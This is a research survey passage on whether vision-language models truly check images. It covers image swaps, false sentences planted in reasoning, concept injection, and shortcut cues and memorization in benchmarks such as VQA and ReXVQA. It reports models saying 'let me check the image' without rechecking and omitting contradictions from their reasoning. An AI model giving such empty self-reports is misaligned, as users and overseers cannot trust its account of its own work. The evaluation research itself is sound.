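Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, used the same image pairs to find out which parts of the old text matter. They tested 16 models, each on the pairs where it could answer correctly for both images. Deleting the sentences with observations and deductions, such as the size of the angle, increased the share of correct new answers by 44 percentage points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting the stated final answer had little effect on which answer the models preferred. So the models were mostly working out the answer again from the old observations and deductions, rather than just repeating it.

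Fan and colleagues also replaced the announcement of a check, such as "let me check the figure again", with a neutral phrase. In four versions of Qwen3-VL, this changed the shares of old and new answers by at most 0.8 percentage points, so the announcement itself had little effect on the final answer.

Even when a model answers correctly after the swap, it may still be relying on its old reasoning. Fan and colleagues took cases where a model had reached the new answer, deleted what it had written about the new image, and left that image in place. When the model continued, it gave the old answer 69 percent of the time. In matched cases without the old reasoning, it gave that answer only 7 percent of the time after the same deletion.

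### Why a user's request works better

Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking recovered to 85.4 percent when a user wrote "Check the image again and re-examine." The model still had its old reasoning when it recovered, which means it could use the new image despite the misleading text but had failed to act on its own announcement.

Shi and colleagues tested what makes the request effective. Inserting only the markers that end the model's turn and start a new one gave 37.9 percent. Inserting an alarming message about an image mismatch into the model's own text gave 47.8 percent. Both were well below the result for a real request in a new turn. This may be because "let me check" near the end of a solution is usually followed by a confirmation in training data, whereas a new turn calls for a new answer.

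A new turn may help less than these figures suggest. When Fan and colleagues asked the question again in a new turn, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the new answer only 22.6 percent of the time and the old one 7.0 percent, so it had mostly dropped the old answer without reaching the right one. Newer models did much better, with Gemma-4-31B giving the new answer 88.0 percent of the time and the old one 4.4 percent.

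Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on earlier ones. They compared attention to the visual tokens over the 100 tokens before and after each kind of prompt. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, this attention rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own announcement and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. They conclude that the model attends too little to the image when it announces that it is looking again.

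The data support this less clearly than the paper suggests. Attention nearly doubled after the model's own announcement. The rise after the user's request was twice as large, but mainly because attention started lower. The final levels were close (2.41 and 2.85), and in another layer they were almost equal (1.20 and 1.21). Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain accuracies of 34 and 85 percent.

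A more direct test did show that attention matters. Doubling the attention weights on the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score from 36.6 to 54.8 percent, still well below the 76.0 percent it reached without the old reasoning.

### Is it fair to swap the image?

Images don't normally change in the middle of an answer, so a model can reasonably rely on the notes it has already made about them. A person who has just read an angle as 60° wouldn't expect it to be 50° a moment later.

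Shi and colleagues swap the image between runs. They start a new run with the new image, the question and the old reasoning, and the model processes all of it from the beginning, without the old image. The input therefore looks just like an answer in which the model misread the figure, which is the situation a second look is supposed to catch.

Inserting the phrase doesn't explain the failure either. Thinking versions wrote similar phrases on their own in 93 to 97 percent of responses, and when Shi and colleagues swapped the image at those points, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 35.3 percent, about the same as before. The similarity of the images doesn't explain it either, because the same model detected a swap to a completely unrelated picture in only 35.6 percent of cases after its own announcement, compared with 98.3 percent after a user's request.

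The objection is stronger if it is about how often skipping the check causes errors. In ordinary use, most of a model's notes on an image are probably right, so skipping the check will often do no harm. The 55-point fall shows that the announcement is an unreliable self-report, but it doesn't measure how many everyday errors result.

Fan and colleagues studied mistakes that models had made without any swap, which is closer to ordinary use. Four versions of Qwen3-VL corrected 21 to 42 percent of these mistakes with the faulty reasoning left in place and 46 to 61 percent without it.

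VisualSwap can't test most commercial models, because their programming interfaces don't let outsiders insert text into a response. Shi and colleagues could test only the user's request on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model scored 86.1 percent, compared with 88.5 percent on the images alone. This result doesn't show whether Gemini's own statements that it is checking are any more reliable.

### Planting a false sentence and leaving the image alone

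In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) leave the image unchanged and insert one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning. For example, they insert "The walls of the bathroom are blue" when the photograph shows walls of another color, then ask about the walls. They tested ten open thinking models on 3,000 questions, 1,000 each about photographs, charts and mathematical problems rendered as images.

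Each model was scored only on questions that it answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one. On the photographs, average accuracy was 94 percent with a neutral sentence, so inserting text did little harm by itself. With the false sentence, the models gave the right answer only 50 percent of the time and the answer implied by the sentence 46 percent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 84 percent for Gemma-4-26B to 16 percent for ERNIE-4.5-VL. Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the errors, because average accuracy was only 47.5 percent even on questions that the models had originally answered with a probability above 0.99.

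The models did much better with charts (69 percent) and mathematics (78 percent). They also did better when Lyu and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description containing the same fact. On questions that a model could answer from either source, accuracy with the false sentence rose from 50 to 86 percent, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 40 to 95 percent. These models can reject a false statement in their own reasoning, but they do so less reliably when the evidence is visual. Part of the gap may arise because the descriptions state the relevant fact in words, which makes the contradiction easier to find.

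Beginning the false sentence with "Looking at the image" made InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B less likely to correct the mistake, though the phrase would reassure a reader. The share of correct answers across all three kinds of question fell from 61 to 44 percent for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70 to 55 percent for MiMo-VL-7B.

An announced check helped somewhat here, unlike in VisualSwap. Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" right after the false sentence raised accuracy on photographs for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. It may work better because it refers to a single claim and comes before the model has reasoned from that claim. It also led some models to reject true statements. On charts, Qwen3.6-35B kept its correct answer only 80 percent of the time when the inserted sentence was true. Some loss was to be expected, because the way Lyu and colleagues chose the questions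 made the starting figure 100 percent, but a neutral sentence lowered this model's accuracy by only about 1 percent.

Lyu and colleagues' attention results don't fit the explanation that models fail because they stop looking at the image. Models that adopted the false claim still gave the image at least 74 percent as much attention as those that rejected it, and 9 of 12 comparisons showed no clear difference. MiMo-VL-7B's attention was equally concentrated on the object in question whether it adopted or rejected the false claim. Doubling attention to the image changed the share of correct answers by no more than 5 points in two models, compared with 18 points for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in VisualSwap. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but high attention to an image doesn't prove that a model has checked anything against it.

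Models also often fail to mention that the image affected their answer. In more than half of the cases where they rejected the false sentence, they evidently drew on the image but used the correct fact without mentioning the contradiction.

Training can change this behavior. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B on examples of reasoning that contain a false sentence, followed by a check against the image and a correction. On new questions, the model's accuracy rose from 61 to 88 percent, compared with 70 percent after similar training without false sentences. Accuracy was still 87 percent when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", a wording not used in training.

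### Injecting a concept and asking where it came from

To test a model's claim that it sees X, an experimenter can introduce an idea by some route other than the image and ask the model where the idea came from. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the corresponding human ability to distinguish what one perceived from what one imagined.

The method, concept injection, comes from research on text-only models. An experimenter finds a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, adds it while the model is running, and asks whether the model notices an injected "thought". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time in the original experiments, with almost no false alarms.

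*Did I See It or Think It?* extends the test to six vision-language models and 150 concepts, all objects that are easy to picture. To get the pattern for "airplane", the researchers record the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt "Tell me about airplane", subtract the average for 50 unrelated words, and scale the result to length 1. They then add this vector *v* to the activity *h* at a chosen layer:

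*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖*v*

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, so α = 0.2 adds a vector 20 percent as long as the original activity. They add it only at the positions where the model writes its answer, and leave the image and the question unchanged.

The model reads in its prompt that the experimenter sometimes injects thoughts and that these are separate from the image. It must name the main object it sees, say whether there was an injection, and name the injected thought. A response counts as a correct identification only if the model reports an injection, names the right concept, and doesn't also list the concept as something it sees.

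With a plain gray image, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 44.7 percent of trials and correctly identified the concept in 34.7 percent. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength that worked best on 50 of the concepts, but the result for the other 100 was nearly as good, at 33.0 percent. Several controls make simpler explanations unlikely:

- **False alarms:** without an injection, the model reported one in only 3 of 972 trials.
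- **Any disturbance:** it never reported an injection when the researchers added a random vector of the same relative strength.
- **A habit of saying yes:** injections never changed a correct "No" to "Yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions.
- **Blurting out the concept:** injecting "airplane" makes a model more likely to write "airplane" whatever the question. When the prompt asked only for the first word that came to mind, the model wrote the exact concept in 3.3 percent of trials, compared with 31.3 percent when it asked about thoughts.

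The other five models did not pass this last control. The table gives the results with a gray image. In both columns for naming the concept, an answer counts only if it uses the exact word.

| Model | Reports injection of a concept (%) | Reports injection of a random vector (%) | Identifies the concept (%) | Names it as first word in mind (%) | Says it sees the concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
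| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 21.3 | 5.3 | – | 48.7 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't follow the format of the first-word prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B reported more injections than any other model but could rarely name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same pattern in two large text-only models. The Qwen3 model they tested detected up to 54 percent of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 14 percent correctly. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They argue that a model can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess. Testers should therefore score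 detection and naming separately.

### A visible object changes the report

Gemma-3-27B's success depended on the image having almost no content. When the image showed an unrelated object, correct identification of the injected concept fell from 34.7 to 2.7 percent. The model usually named the visible object correctly but reported an injection in only 15.3 percent of trials. With real photographs, identification of the injected concept fell from 41.7 to 1.9 percent.

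To find out when this happens, the researchers replaced the model's internal activity for the object's image with its activity for the gray image, starting at different layers. Replacing it from layer 15 of 62 restored identification to 33 percent. Replacing it from layer 25 or later didn't help, and the model then said it saw the injected concept in 69 to 77 percent of trials. This suggests that by layer 25 the model has registered that the image shows something, and that the injected concept can then fill in what it is.

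A model can therefore report the same concept as a thought or as something it saw, and small changes can decide which. With the gray image, Gemma-3-27B never said it saw the concept at α = 0.1, but did so in 51 percent of trials at α = 0.4. Dropping the sentence explaining that thoughts are separate from the image cut correct identification to 10 percent and raised false reports of seeing the concept to 65 percent. Asking about the injection before asking what was visible reduced identification to zero.

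A zero of this kind on one prompt doesn't establish that a model can't tell where an idea came from, because the information may still be there. When the researchers kept the questions in that order but added another vector that pushes the model toward reporting an injection, the model correctly identified 38.7 percent of the concepts. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a text-only Qwen model. Asked directly about an earlier injection, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.3 percent. That rose to 39.9 percent, with few false alarms, after it read a document about how such introspection might work. In both cases the layers just before the output favored "Yes" more strongly than the final answer did.

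Gemma-3-27B reported seeing concepts that the researchers had injected into its visual processing. For each concept, they built a vector from the model's activity on pictures of it and added that vector to the visual tokens. At one layer, the model reported seeing the concept in 62 percent of trials and never reported an injection. For example, it described pizzas when given a photograph of a zebra.

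Whether this counts as a failure of reality monitoring is debatable. The report "I see pizzas" was false about the photograph, but it matched the model's visual activity, which resembled its activity for a picture of pizzas. The model may have had no information showing that an experimenter caused that activity. When the researchers injected a concept only while the model was writing its answer, "I see X" was wrong about both the photograph and the visual activity.

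Models can do much better when they only have to distinguish between two ordinary inputs. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave 11 models an image with a caption that described something else, and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B almost always answered from the right source. This is an easier task because the question names the source and the model only has to retrieve its content. Adding trained vectors to the markers around the image and the caption made Qwen2.5-VL-32B answer from the wrong source nearly every time.

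### Captions and yes/no answers can disagree

The last experiment in *Did I See It or Think It?* removes all mention of thoughts. The researchers took 108 ordinary photographs and injected an object that was absent according to the labels. They then asked Gemma-3-27B either to write a one-sentence caption or, as in POPE, to say whether the object was in the image.

| What the researchers injected | Captions that mention the absent object (%) |
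|---|---|
| Nothing, a random vector or a different object | 0 |
| The object, while the model writes (α = 0.2) | 5 |
| The object, while the model writes (α = 0.4) | 42 |
| The object, at the visual tokens (α = 0.2) | 87 |

The yes/no answers changed much less. The model wrongly answered yes about the absent object in 7 percent of the photographs without an injection and in 12 to 19 percent with one. Injecting a different object or a random vector had a similar effect, so even this small rise wasn't specific to the object in the question.

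These figures imply that for at least 68 percent of the photographs (87 minus 19), the model would mention the object in a caption but deny it was there when asked directly. We therefore can't assume that captions and yes/no answers will agree, although the POPE paper offered such agreement as a check on its method.

The yes/no answers were more accurate than the captions here, because the objects were in fact absent. But a tester who relied on yes/no probes would have found a modest rise in false alarms and missed that most captions now described something that wasn't there. This may be because a caption can mention only a few things, so a strongly active concept can displace what is actually in the photograph, while a direct question makes the model weigh the evidence for one object.

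A caption that names an object is therefore weak evidence that the image contains it, and a correct "No" is weak evidence that the model won't describe the object a moment later. The 87 percent doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers caused the error themselves, in one model and at a layer where they knew the injection worked. But it does show that the two formats can give very different results for the same model, so someone who needs reliable captions should check the captions themselves against the photographs.

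## Finding the shortcuts in a benchmark

The checks so far examine what a model does, but the benchmark needs checking too, because its questions, answer options or images may contain cues that give away the correct answers. If they do, any model's high score shows little about perception.

To find these cues, a tester removes part of the input and checks whether a model can still score above chance. If a question really requires both the photograph and the text, neither should be enough alone. Different baselines expose different cues:

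| Baseline | What the model receives | What a high score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Nothing | Some answers are correct much more often than others |
| Text only | Question and any options | Clues in the wording, general knowledge or memorized questions |
| Options only | Answer options | The correct option stands out by its position, length or style |
| No question | Image and options | The wrong options don't fit the image |
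| Image only | Image | The way the image was made or edited gives the answer away |

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the shortcut gap, which is text-only accuracy minus the chance level. They caution that removing a whole input changes the task. A model might do badly without an image just because the prompt is unusual, so a small gap doesn't prove that the text contains no cues.

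A tester can prompt an existing model with the reduced input or train a model on it. A prompted model can use only its general knowledge and whatever it remembers of the benchmark. A trained one can also learn patterns specific to the benchmark, such as a phrase that mostly appears in questions whose answer is no. Training is therefore better for finding cues, but a cue that takes thousands of examples to learn may not have helped the models usually tested on the benchmark.

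### Some answers are right too often

The best-known case is VQA, an early and widely used dataset of questions about photographs. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 614,000 questions on 204,721 photographs from COCO, the collection that POPE also uses. They asked people to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" and that required the image. They also ran several baselines:

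| What the model used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "yes") | 29.7 |
| Only the type of question, such as "How many" | 37.5 |
| Image only | 28.1 |
| Question only | 50.4 |
| Question and image | 57.8 |

The image raised accuracy by only about 7 points over the question alone. It didn't help with questions that began with "Is there", where accuracy was 86.5 percent without the image and 86.4 percent with it. People who answered without the photograph scored 40.8 percent, lower than the question-only model. They had to rely on common sense, while the model had learned from the training data which answers were frequent in the dataset.

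Some of these scores look high partly because of the scoring rule. Ten people answered each question, and a model got full credit for any answer that at least three of them gave. Always answering "yes" therefore earned 70.8 percent on the yes/no questions, although only 58.8 percent of the yes/no answers in the dataset were "yes". A tester has to score the guesses by the benchmark's own rule to get the right chance level.

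Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) explain in *Making the V in VQA Matter* why the answers were so predictable. People wrote their questions while looking at the photograph, so they tended to ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87 percent accuracy. "Tennis" was correct for 41 percent of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39 percent of those that began "How many".

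The answer had to be uncertain for each question, so making every answer equally common across the dataset wouldn't have been enough. Questions that began "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98 percent of the time, and a model could exploit that even if "yes" and "no" were equally common overall. *Yin and Yang* had already solved this for yes/no questions in 2015, using pairs of clip-art scenes with opposite answers. Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. This produced the rebalanced dataset, VQA v2.0, in 2017.

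They then tested models trained on the original data with both sets of questions:

| Model | Original questions (%) | Rebalanced questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 27.4 | 24.0 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 VQA competition | 60.4 | 54.2 |

Goyal and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the models had relied on language priors. That seems right, but it doesn't mean MCB had ignored the photographs. MCB lost 6 points and the question-only model lost 7, so MCB's lead stayed at 12 to 13 points. Most of the points MCB lost may have come from good guesses. The new photographs could also account for some of the drop, because workers chose them from images that resembled the originals.

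The pairs gave clearer evidence of a failure to use the image. Another model trained on the original data gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9 percent of pairs, although the correct answers differed in about nine pairs out of ten. It got both right in only 13.5 percent of pairs. Training on the rebalanced data lowered the first figure to 49.4 percent and raised the second to 17.7 percent.

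The rebalancing was incomplete. For 22 percent of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24, often because the answer rarely varies, as with the color of a banana. A question-only model trained on the new data still scored 43.0 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for always giving the same answer. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since anyone who reads "What color is the car?" knows to answer with a color.

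### Options that give the answer away

Multiple-choice questions can contain further cues, such as the position of the correct answer. In a 2026 study of 3D reasoning, one task was to count the blocks in an object from two views. As a control, the researchers also offered five possible numbers and always put the correct one third. Without any images, Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time and scored 100 percent.

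The model may not have worked out the pattern. If the numbers were in order of size, the middle one would be a natural guess for a model with no other information. When the images were supplied, the average accuracy of twelve open models was 39 points higher with multiple choice than when they wrote the number themselves. Some improvement was to be expected, because guessing among five options gives a 20 percent chance of being correct, but someone who saw only the multiple-choice scores would greatly overestimate how well the models can count blocks.

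Asking for a written answer doesn't remove every such problem. In the same study, three models had to say, without images, how many floors of an object were visible. All three answered 3 every time, which was right for 43 percent of the objects.

Shuffling the options removes the cue from their position but not from their content. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, tested models on questions about Polish culture and language. They repeated each multiple-choice question with the options rotated through every position and gave credit only if the model was right each time. This strict rule lowered the chance level to 0.4 percent. They then removed either the question or the image:

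| Model | Full input (%) | No question (%) | No image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 65.9 | 56.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B (thinking) | 64.1 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 4.4 |

The models could often pick the right answer without seeing the question, which is easy when only one option fits the picture. For example, if a photograph shows a kitchen and the options are a refrigerator, a tractor, a tent and a canoe, the answer is almost certainly the refrigerator. Kołos and colleagues had run the same check while building the benchmark and reviewed the questions that models often got right this way. The cue remained after that review, so it is hard to remove.

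A model using this shortcut can ignore the question but still needs the image. The scores without a question are decent evidence that the models recognized something in the pictures, but poor evidence that they could find the particular detail needed to answer a question. Accuracy without the question was close to 50 percent for yes/no questions and zero for open-ended ones, which fits the explanation that the answer options supplied the cue.

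An options-only baseline removes both the image and the question. If a model still scores above chance, the correct options must differ from the wrong ones in some way unrelated to the image. They may be longer or more carefully worded. Options can also reveal the type of question. To make this harder to infer, Agrawal and colleagues included the ten most common answers in the dataset among the 18 options for each question in the multiple-choice version of VQA. The options also included plausible wrong answers from people who hadn't seen the photograph. A question-only model still scored 55.9 percent, compared with 62.7 percent for a model that also had the image.

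### Wording and image edits that reveal the label

Some benchmarks test whether a model recognizes when an image doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. To score well, a model has to decline the unanswerable questions and answer the others. Benchmark builders usually have to create the unanswerable questions by altering ordinary questions or images, and the alterations can leave traces.

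He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, looked for such traces in three benchmarks. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question with any answer options or the image alone, and recorded its internal activity just before it would have started to answer. They then trained a small network to predict from this activity whether the question was answerable, and tested it on held-out examples.

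| Benchmark | Text only, average (%) | Text only, worst category (%) | Image only, average (%) | Image only, worst category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54.0 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 58.1 |
| MM-UPD | 90.2 | 99.8 | 54.4 | 74.7 |
| TUBench | 68.7 | 77.9 | 60.9 | 99.7 |

"Worst" here means the category that was easiest to predict. In MM-UPD, the text alone nearly always revealed whether a question was answerable. This isn't always a flaw, because some questions have no valid answer whatever the image shows, such as one that asks what color a refrigerator is and offers only animals as options. A model is right to decline such a question, but declining it doesn't show that the model checked the image.

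The result also doesn't show that the models people test on MM-UPD rely on the wording. He and Chen's network learned from labelled examples which patterns went with unanswerable questions. A model that is tested on the benchmark for the first time has no such labels, although it may recognize some of the more obvious mismatches.

TUBench has a different problem because it makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. In one category, the image alone predicted the label 99.7 percent of the time, so a model could do well by declining to answer whenever it detected a blank cell, without reading the question. The average over all categories was only 60.9 percent, which would have hidden the problem.

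Withholding the image wouldn't reveal this shortcut. Accuracy would drop even if models used the image only to detect the blank cell, so the tester might wrongly conclude that the benchmark is sound. An image-only baseline reveals the cue because it measures how well the image predicts the answer without the question. A tester could also ask about a filled cell in the same table. A model that declines because of the blank cell elsewhere will get that question wrong.

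Single-input baselines can miss shortcuts that require both inputs, such as guessing from co-occurring objects. A model using this shortcut needs the photograph to recognize a kitchen, for example, and the question to know which object to guess, so it might score at chance with only one of them. Detecting this shortcut requires questions like those in POPE's adversarial version, or images edited to remove only the object in question.

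### Questions the model may have memorized

A model may also answer without an image because it saw the question during training. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tried to separate such questions from those that are easy to answer from the text alone. One of its examples of the latter is "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which comes with an unnecessary map. Another asks for the shape of a "round dirt circle".

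To estimate how common such questions were, the researchers gave benchmark questions to eight language models without the images. At least six of the eight answered correctly on 57.2 percent of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and on 46.2 percent in AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. If the models had guessed independently among four options, that would have happened on about 0.4 percent of questions.

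Memorization is harder to detect, because a model can give the same correct answer whether it remembered it or worked it out. The researchers compared each vision-language model, without images, with the language model it was built from. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6 percent on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than its language model, Mixtral-8x7B. With the images, it scored 44.8 percent. The researchers suspected that Sphinx-X-MoE's training on images and text had included some of the test questions.

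Other results in the same paper suggest that part of the gap arose because language models sometimes refuse to answer a question about a missing image or answer in the wrong format. When the researchers put two solved examples in the prompt to reduce these problems, Mixtral's score rose from 25.7 to 35.1 percent, cutting the gap to 8.5 points. Yi-VL-34B, which they had also cited, beat its language model by 15.0 points on ScienceQA, but by only 0.7 points when the language model was given two examples. The vision-language models might have improved with examples too, so the smaller gaps aren't exact measures of memorization either.

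Refusals can bring a score below chance. On the SEED benchmark, where random guessing gives 24.3 percent, GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1 percent without images. It scored 26.8 percent when given two examples. Claude Sonnet 5's unusually low score without images on the Polish benchmark might also reflect refusals. Anyone who runs a text-only baseline should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

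The researchers then built MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions from existing benchmarks. They discarded questions that more than two of the eight language models could answer, then checked the rest by hand. But a public benchmark can end up in the training data of later models, so a check against the language models of 2024 can't rule out memorization by newer ones.

Asadi and colleagues found a more direct sign that models have learned about particular benchmarks. They withheld the images and added a sentence naming the benchmark to Gemini 3 Pro's prompt, such as "You are answering questions from the MicroVQA dataset". This raised the model's accuracy on both MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. A benchmark's name contains no information about any particular image, so the model seems to have learned something about these benchmarks in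 training.

That could mean the model had memorized test questions, or that it knew what kinds of answers the benchmark tends to have. The name might also help by indicating the subject or difficulty. A useful control would be to give the model the name of a made-up dataset on the same subject. If "MicroscopeQA" helped as much as "MicroVQA", memory of the real benchmark would be an unlikely explanation. In the meantime, it is better to leave the name out of benchmark prompts. Asadi and colleagues included it in their prompts for all six benchmarks where they compared models with and without images.

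### Answering chest X-ray questions without the X-rays

The strongest demonstration of shortcuts in a benchmark comes from *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. About 36 percent of the questions ask about findings that are present, and 37 percent ask about findings that are absent. Most of the rest ask what could explain the findings.

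Of the models Pal and colleagues tested, MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored highest, at 83.2 percent. They also had three radiology residents answer questions on 200 randomly chosen cases. The best resident scored 77.3 percent and MedGemma 83.8 percent. They called this a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance in interpreting chest X-rays.

Asadi and colleagues then tested how well a model could answer ReXVQA's questions without the X-rays. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. It was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the benchmark's questions. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, with all the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists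 by more than 10 percent on average.

The model had no image input, so it couldn't have examined an X-ray, yet some of the explanations it wrote for its answers were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations. The test questions weren't in its training data, so it couldn't have memorized them either. The answers must have been predictable from patterns in the text that the training and test questions share.

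These patterns may come from how Pal and colleagues made the questions, though the experiment doesn't identify them. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. It based the correct option on the report but had to make up three wrong ones, which may differ in wording or in how common the condition is. Questions about what an X-ray does not show may be especially predictable, because radiologists routinely rule out the same few problems, such as a collapsed lung, and these may often be the correct answer. Training the same model on the options alone, or measuring its accuracy separately for each type of question, could test these ideas.

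Pal and colleagues had radiologists review 100 of every 1,000 questions, and a separate check of 200 questions found only one that didn't match its X-ray. A reviewer who reads one question at a time can confirm that it is accurate and requires expertise, but can't tell that its answer fits a pattern across thousands of others. Training a model on the text alone is a much better way to find such a pattern.

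The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA isn't enough to establish that a model can interpret chest X-rays. It also undermines the comparison with the residents, who hadn't practiced on 100,000 questions from the same source. A model that had could outscore them because it had learned patterns in the questions, even if it was no better at interpreting X-rays. Each resident answered only about 200 questions, so each of their scores also has a margin of error of roughly 6 points.

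These results don't prove that MedGemma or the frontier models ignored the X-rays. The text-only model shows that a high score is possible without the images, but another model may reach a similar score by using them. The residents also scored lower than the text-only model, and that isn't evidence that they ignored the X-rays. If the text-only model's cues take many thousands of ReXVQA questions to learn, the frontier models may not have been able to use them.

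To find out what the other models relied on, a tester would have to give them the ReXVQA questions without the X-rays or with another patient's X-rays. Asadi and colleagues withheld images from frontier models on six benchmarks, but ReXVQA wasn't one of them. If MedGemma's accuracy fell from 83 percent to near the 25 percent chance level, the text-only model's success would be weak evidence of how MedGemma reached its score. If it barely fell, MedGemma could have got most of its score from the text too.

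## Measuring how much of a score needs the image

Researchers estimate how much of a score depends on the images by combining sighted accuracy (*S*), blind accuracy (*B*) and sometimes the chance level (*C*). Different formulas can make the same model seem to depend on the images heavily or hardly at all.

### Three ways to compare the scores

- **Image gain** = *S* − *B*, the number of percentage points that the images add.
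- **Mirage score** = *B* / *S*, the share of its accuracy that a model keeps without the images. Asadi and colleagues use this measure. It is unrelated to the mirage rate, which counts responses that fail to mention a missing image.
- **Corrected share** = (*B* − *C*) / (*S* − *C*), the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, call it blind retention.

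The corrected share is *k* without the image divided by *k* with it, where *k* is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly without guessing. If the model picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*C*, where *C* is chance accuracy, so *k* = (accuracy − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

The table shows what the measures give for an invented model that scores 80 percent with the images and can only guess without them.

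| Format | Chance level (%) | Blind accuracy (%) | Image gain (points) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50 | 50 | 30 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Four options | 25 | 25 | 55 | 31 | 0 |
| Open-ended | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

On the two-option test, a report that the model "keeps 62.5 percent of its accuracy without the images" would be true, even though the model scores no better than chance without them.

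The correction also matters on real benchmarks. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BLINK, a perception benchmark, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams. The mirage scores were almost the same, 83 percent on BLINK and 85 percent on MathVerse, but the corrected shares were 27 and 66 percent, so text was much more useful on MathVerse.

### Do frontier models keep 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy?

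Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks with and without the images. Three are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three are general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent.

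They also report that blind accuracy exceeded the image gain for every model on every benchmark, and conclude that the non-visual part of each score is larger than the visual part. But *B* is larger than *S* − *B* whenever a model keeps more than half of its accuracy without the image, and guessing can be enough to do that. On a balanced two-option test, a guessing model gets 50 percent, so the images can add at most 50 points, and even a model with perfect vision would have a blind accuracy at least as large as its image gain. VQA-RAD, as used here, consists of 430 yes/no questions, so the result on that benchmark is not very informative. With four options, guessing alone produces the same result for any model whose sighted accuracy is below 50 percent.

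The paper gives enough figures to correct the scores of three of the models for chance on three benchmarks. The blind accuracies below come from its counts of correct answers. Chance is 20 percent for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which the paper describes as having five answer options, and 25 percent for MMMU-Pro, which it describes as having four.

| Benchmark | Model | Sighted (%) | Blind (%) | Image gain (points) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected share (%) |
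|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 18 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 19 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 37 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 22 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 17 | 75 | 64 |
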